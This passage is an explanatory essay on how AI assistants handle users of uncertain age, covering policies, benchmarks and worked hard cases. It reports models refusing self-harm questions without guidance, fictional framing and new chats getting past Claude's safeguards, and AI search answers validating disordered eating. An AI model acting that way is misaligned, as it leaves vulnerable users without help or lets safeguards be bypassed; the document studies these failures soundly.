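| Feature | Cost of restricting adults | Harm to minors | Reasonable default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging users to hide self-harm | Almost none | Grave | Block for everyone |
| Sincerely claiming to be human | Almost none | Serious for young children | Block for everyone |
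| Sexual role-play | High for those who want it | High | Block until the user proves to be an adult |
| Memory of personal details | Moderate | Uncertain, perhaps moderate | Turn off for likely minors |
| Accurate facts about contraception | High | Probably less than the benefit | Leave on for everyone |

For the first two features, H is so large compared with C that the provider hardly needs to know anyone's age. For contraception, H may be negative because a 16-year-old is usually worse off without the information, in which case no age check can improve on answering her.

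Neither state's law is this selective. New York requires the same age check for flattery as for sexually explicit conversation, and a California provider that opts to protect everyone must apply the whole list of protections. The provider can instead determine users' ages and voluntarily extend some protections to adults, such as the ban on claiming to be human.

The formula also relies on averages, which hide differences between people. Suppose a restriction costs the average adult $1 a year. Every adult could lose $1, or one in 1,000 could lose $1,000 because she is a nurse who can't ask about overdoses. The total is the same, but the nurse has a much stronger complaint. Similarly, an eight-year-old and a 17-year-old are both minors, but a protection that suits one may be useless or insulting to the other.

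Rights don't fit easily into the calculation. Frankfurter did not compare the size of the harm to Michigan's children with the size of the loss to its adult readers. Someone who believes that adults have a right to read what they like, or that children have a right to protection, will not give up that right just because the harm to children (H) or the loss to adults (C) is large. The formula is more useful to a private provider choosing among lawful designs than to a court deciding what a state may require.

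Finally, the table applies only if restricted adults stay restricted. If the default is removable, an adult can take an age check instead of bearing C. Suppose H is 20 times C, every adult takes the check, and no minor passes it. Extending the default from flagged users to everyone would then protect 10 more minors, preventing harm equal to 200C, and would make 810 more adults prove their age. This is worthwhile if the burden of the check on each of those adults is less than about a quarter of C. A private proof of age that takes ten seconds on a phone might well meet that condition. But for a 19-year-old who has no passport and whose face and typing both suggest an age of 17, the check could be a greater burden than the restriction.

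## How an assistant should answer when the user's age is unclear

An account's age setting may not match the person typing. A 19-year-old may be restricted to the teenagers' version of an assistant, and a nine-year-old may be using her father's verified account. The assistant still has to answer both, using only the conversation and its provider's rules.

### What providers tell their models

OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, has included principles for users aged 13 to 17 since December 2025. In *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), OpenAI commits to putting teenagers' safety first even when this conflicts with other goals, encouraging them to seek support offline, treating them neither as small children nor as adults, and being clear about what they can expect. OpenAI describes this as consistent with its Teen Safety Blueprint, an earlier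 policy document.

The model should take extra care with topics such as self-harm, romantic role-play, drugs and disordered eating. Fox News reports that it should also avoid helping teenagers hide risky behaviour from their caregivers, and that the limits apply even if a request is framed as fictional, historical or educational. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (August 2026) adds that ChatGPT should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence, or imply that it has feelings or consciousness.

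ChatGPT rarely has to judge age from one conversation, because the user's account usually determines whether the teenagers' rules apply. Anthropic's assistant, Claude, is for adults only and has no teenagers' version. *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants the model to behave, says Claude should adjust if there are explicit or implicit indications that a user is a minor, and err on the side of age-appropriate answers. It also says Claude should not make unfounded assumptions about age from indirect or inconclusive information. Claude should clearly adjust for a user who writes "I'm in eighth grade", but not for one who merely spells badly. A passing mention of a maths teacher is less clear, and Claude has to use its judgement.

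Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude* explains that the company also disables accounts that appear to belong to minors, and restores them if the user proves to be an adult through Yoti, an age-verification company. Losing an account is a much heavier consequence than getting a gentler answer, so it should require stronger evidence. The risk of losing his account also gives a 16-year-old a good reason never to mention school, which leaves Claude with less evidence of his age if he later asks about something dangerous.

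*Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* reports that Meta announced temporary rules in 2025. Meta said it would train its models to avoid conversations with minors that involve sexual flirtation or describe self-harm, and it deleted passages in its internal standards that had permitted romantic interactions with children. The self-harm rule could backfire if a model applied it too broadly, because a 14-year-old who says she has cut herself needs a reply. Character.AI announced a ban on minors the same year, making age a condition of entry rather than something its characters should adapt to.

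### Whether models notice and adapt

In the benchmark by Arif and colleagues, some prompts only hinted that the user was a child. In one, the user mentioned a school friend's funny-looking drawing just before asking, "Is it okay to lie if it makes someone happy?" With no sign of age, the 13 models' average scores ranged from 2.74 to 3.31 out of 5. Hints raised scores by 0.89 points on average, about half the 1.67-point gain from a stated age.

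Most of the faults were in how the answers were given. Without hints, 88% of answers were unsuited to a child's stage of development, while 13.5% inappropriately escalated the situation or enabled something harmful. The 88% is partly due to the test's focus on children. The self-harm results are more worrying, because 84% of those answers were refusals without adequate guidance. A quarter of the 65 answers to children whose parent or relative might have been harming them simply recommended talking to a parent or family member.

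Models showed a different weakness with teenagers, answering ordinary requests less suitably than risky ones. *Beyond Prompt Heuristics* (Misra, Okite and Mihalcea, 2026) tested six models with 118 requests after telling them that the user was a teen. Of these requests, 43 involved sex, alcohol or other substances, such as which e-cigarette to buy first, and the other 75 were ordinary requests for films and television series. All six models did worse on the ordinary requests, by 15 to 80 percentage points, although the smallest gap could be due to chance. Qwen3.5-27B handled every risky request acceptably but gave unsuitable answers to 80% of the ordinary ones, often by recommending films and series rated for adults.

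Misra and colleagues then changed one word, asking for an "explicit" or "naughty" movie instead of a "good" one. Unsuitable answers generally became less common in five of the six models, mostly because those models refused more often, but became much more common in the sixth, Gemini-3-Flash. Several of these models seem to react to alarming words rather than to what suits a 14-year-old, since a model that took the user's age into account would have recommended suitable films when asked for a "good" movie.

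A failure involving an adult-rated film is fairly minor, and many parents would let a 16-year-old watch one. Several of the six models are also the smaller, cheaper versions in their families. But OpenAI added one of them, GPT-5.4 mini, to the free version of ChatGPT in March 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*. Teenagers may well have used it there, though with ChatGPT's other safeguards in place.

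Broader tests also raise concerns. *Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages* (2025), which used 1,200 simulated conversations, argues that safety training implicitly targets a "modal adult user". In *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety and the Results are Concerning*, Herlin reports that the average model failed nearly half of the child-safety scenarios in the KORA benchmark. KORA also tested 11 apps as a 10- or 15-year-old would use them, and the highest grade was a B, which only one app received.

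Common Sense Media (2026) tested Claude in March and found that its age checks worked inconsistently and that a user could bypass them by starting a new chat. Even when a check worked, the answers could be too detailed or too mature for a teenager. An assistant can therefore miss the signs that a user is a child, or detect them and still answer badly, and better age detection would fix only the first problem.

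### Three kinds of answer

An assistant that isn't sure of the user's age can respond in one of three ways. A *common answer* is the same for everyone and careful enough for a minor. An *adapted answer* has the same substance but is presented to suit a younger reader. A *restricted answer* withholds something or directs the user elsewhere.

The same answer suits children and adults when a danger affects both, such as self-harm, extreme dieting or mixing medicines. If one answer is best for both a 14-year-old and a 40-year-old, the assistant doesn't need to guess the user's age.

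The common answer can be the right choice even if it is slightly worse for everybody. Suppose it is one unit less useful to each user than an answer written for their age, while a tailored answer is no less useful if the guess about age is right and ten units less useful if it is wrong. Guessing is then better only if it is right more than 90% of the time. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, people were right 73% of the time on the difficult conversations.

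An adapted answer suits subjects that a child may ask about but could misunderstand, such as death, war or where babies come from. The assistant has to guess the user's age, but mistaking an adult for a child does little harm, because an adult who gets a short, plain explanation of inflation can ask for more. Giving a nine-year-old a full explanation is riskier, because the child may give up, or be frightened if the subject is war.

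Restricted answers are appropriate when users ask for things that adults may have and minors should not, such as sexual role-play or help buying alcohol. Misjudging the user's age can have serious consequences here, so the assistant should rely on the account's age check where there is one. Restricted answers also need the most careful wording, because a refusal can leave a distressed child with no other help. Arif and colleagues found this failure in most answers about self-harm.

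### Six hard cases

A user asks, "Can I fast for three days before the school dance?" She is probably a teenager, but she could be a teacher chaperoning. Either way, the assistant should tell her that much of the weight she loses will be water that soon comes back, and that she may feel faint at the dance. It should suggest regular meals rather than give her a fasting plan, ask whether something about the dance is worrying her, and mention seeing a doctor if she is preoccupied with food.

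If the assistant gives everyone that answer, the teacher loses a plan she shouldn't follow without advice anyway, whereas an adult's answer may give a 15-year-old with an eating disorder a timetable for making herself ill. Adults have eating disorders too, which is another reason not to make the answer depend on age. Giving everyone the same answer matters even more in a search engine, which may have only one line of text to judge from. Common Sense Media found that the AI answers in Google's search validated disordered eating and missed clear signs of a child in crisis, and that parents can't turn these answers off.

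A user says that he is 30 and later mentions homework due tomorrow. He may be a 15-year-old who gave a false age, or an adult taking an evening course. Suppose that 10% of users are minors, and that a minor is ten times as likely as an adult to mention homework. The mention of homework then raises the odds that he is a minor from 1:9 to 10:9, or about 53%. If adults are also four times as likely as minors to say they are 30, his stated age lowers the odds to 10:36, or about 22%. These numbers are invented, but they show why an assistant should weigh both clues rather than ignore one.

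If there is a 22% chance that the user is a minor, the right response depends on the request. If he wants help with quadratic equations, his age hardly matters, since hints and worked steps help adults learn too. If he wants a sexual story, 22% is far too high to go ahead without an age check. An adult mistaken for a minor may feel patronised or have to show a passport, while a boy mistaken for an adult may get sexual material, or a finished essay that he should have written himself.

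The third user, who is probably 15, asks what to do if she has missed two contraceptive pills. She needs accurate facts quickly. The assistant should tell her that the advice depends on the type of pill, that she should use condoms in the meantime, and that emergency contraception works best if she takes it soon. It should also suggest that she ask a pharmacist or clinic. Because she may be young, it can add that many clinics see teenagers confidentially, and that she can get help if anyone is pressuring her.

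This answer includes two sentences that an adult doesn't need, but a 15-year-old who gets the adult version without them still learns what to do. Withholding the facts would be a more serious mistake, because she could become pregnant. The headline of Ortutay (2026), *Meet OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn't talk about sex or suicide*, suggests that the chatbot doesn't discuss sex at all, but OpenAI's own announcement refers more narrowly to explicit sexual content.

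She may also ask how to get the pill without her mother finding out. A model that reacts only to the wording could mistake this for a request to hide dangerous behaviour, but she is asking about confidential medical care, which may be the safer route for a girl with a violent parent. If she says she is 11, however, the answer has to change because she may be a victim of abuse. The assistant should put her safety first and help her reach a child-protection service or an adult who isn't involved.

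A novelist writing in a child's voice might paste in a page that begins, "I'm nine and I don't like it when he comes upstairs," and ask what to do next. If the assistant mistakes her for a child, it will ignore her manuscript and send her to a helpline. But a real nine-year-old could send the same words, and an assistant that assumed they were fiction would respond to a disclosure of abuse with notes on pacing.

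Mistaking a minor's real account of harm for fiction is much worse than mistaking a novelist's page for a real account, so the assistant should guard against it even when it thinks the page is fiction. It can ask whether this is a story and, in the same reply, say that if any of it is real, the user has done nothing wrong and can get help, and explain how. This adds only one sentence for a novelist to read. Once she confirms that the page is fiction, the assistant should help her properly and not repeat the message on every page.

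An assistant shouldn't agree to every request that is called fiction, since Common Sense Media found that a fictional frame could get Claude to produce material it would otherwise decline. A suicide scene rarely needs exact doses, so the assistant can leave them out for everyone. It should refuse to sexualise a child in a story, whoever is asking.

The fifth case is a tablet that a father shares with his daughter. In the morning he asks about his divorce. At four o'clock someone asks how volcanoes work "for my projekt". The assistant should explain volcanoes simply, but treat the signs that a child is writing as evidence only about that conversation. If the user is the father, he gets a simpler explanation than he needed. If the assistant reclassified the whole account as a child's, he might lose access that evening to the legal information he was using.

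An assistant that remembers the father's earlier conversations and mistakes his daughter for him might mention the divorce to her. When the writing changes this much, the assistant should stop using personal details from earlier conversations until it knows who it is talking to. Separate profiles would work better, provided the family remembers to switch between them.

Finally, a lonely user writes, "You're the only one I can talk to. Will you be my friend?" The assistant can be kind without claiming to care as a person does. It might say that it is an AI, that it is happy to keep talking, and that it would like to hear about anyone the user used to feel close to. OpenAI added a similar rule for users of all ages in October 2025, according to its release notes. The rule discourages language that could add to a user's isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant, and no user or developer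 can override it.

Age still affects how far a friendship with the assistant should go. An adult widower may reasonably choose an affectionate companion, and if the assistant takes him for a teenager, he may feel rejected by the only one he talks to. If the assistant takes a 14-year-old for an adult, it may give him a devoted character that is always available, which could make finding friends at school seem even less worth the effort. An answer that suits both users is enough for the first conversation, but age matters much more if the user returns every night for a month.

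Product settings can conflict with an assistant's rules. Common Sense Media points out that ChatGPT for Teens lets users make the assistant friendlier, warmer and more enthusiastic, while OpenAI's rules say it should not encourage emotional dependence. A cheerful tone doesn't necessarily create dependence, but early teenagers in the experiment by Kim, Xie and Yang felt closer to the warmer chatbot. OpenAI could test whether teenagers who choose a warmer tone come to rely on ChatGPT more.

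### Asking about age, and saying that an answer has changed

Asking a user's age is easy, but a claim to be an adult is weak evidence, especially just after a refusal. If an assistant declines a request and then asks whether the user is over 18, a 15-year-old will know which answer to give. When a user claims to be an adult, the assistant should use the account's age check instead of relying on the claim.

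Asking the user's age works better when the user has a reason to answer truthfully. Someone who asks how many paracetamol tablets to take for a headache can see why the dose depends on age. In many other cases a different question is more useful. "Is this for you or for someone else?" separates a parent from a child, and in an emergency "Are you safe right now?" matters more than the user's age. The assistant shouldn't make a suicidal user state an age before it offers help.

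If an assistant withholds something because the user may be a minor, it should generally say so. Otherwise an adult may think the information doesn't exist, and won't know that she can correct the mistake about her age. The assistant can briefly explain that the account has protections for under-18s and that an adult can remove them by verifying their age. This reveals that an adult version exists, but a teenager probably knew that already.

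An assistant doesn't need to announce that it has changed how it answers because the user may be a child. Saying "I've made this simpler because you write like a child" would insult an adult and embarrass a 12-year-old. The assistant can offer more detail and let the user decide. But if the user asks directly whether it has adjusted its answers because of a guess about their age, it should answer honestly.

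### Evidence over a long conversation

A single clue should rarely settle a user's age, but several clues can mislead too. Suppose a man who says he is 30 mentions his homework, his teacher and his grade. Leaving aside his stated age, suppose the odds that he is a minor start at 1 to 9. If each clue independently multiplied those odds by ten, they would reach 1,000 to 9, or about 99%. But the clues aren't independent, because anybody on an evening course has all three, so together they provide little more evidence than one. A remark about being too young to drive would add much more.

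The assistant should also consider some clues about age for longer than others. If a user says on Monday that she is 14, the assistant should still consider this on Friday, even if she now says she is 22, unless she verifies her age or someone else is clearly using the account. A mention of homework should count for less time, because it may come from a parent who was helping for one evening.

Carrying evidence of a user's age from one conversation to another is technically hard. Many assistants with memory search past conversations for passages that resemble the new question. A boy's chat about his school prom doesn't resemble his request for a workout routine, so the search may miss the one conversation that reveals his age. *LUCid* (Okite, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,936 questions and long chat histories. In the hardest group, which included questions that depended on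 the user's age, a standard search found a relevant conversation among its top five results less than 1% of the time. Even leading models gave answers that suited the user only about half the time.

Okite and colleagues chose relevant conversations that looked unlike the question, so ordinary histories should be easier to search. A provider could also avoid the search by keeping one line, such as "user said she is 14", always in the model's context. That would be more reliable and expose less of her history than searching everything she has written. But she should be able to correct the line, and it would mislead the assistant whenever her mother used the account.

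When Arif and colleagues told models that the user was a child, the answers started out better but still got worse over five exchanges, at about the same rate as when the models weren't told. The decline came mainly from vaguer refusals and less emotional support, not from more harmful content. A provider that wants to protect children in long conversations therefore has to train the model to stay helpful as well as to keep refusing harmful requests.

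An assistant should carry evidence of danger from one conversation to the next more readily than evidence of age. Common Sense Media's testers showed signs of suicidal thinking in one chat with Claude, then opened a new one and could still get detailed information about harmful substances. An assistant with access to the first conversation should have answered differently in the second, whatever the user's age.
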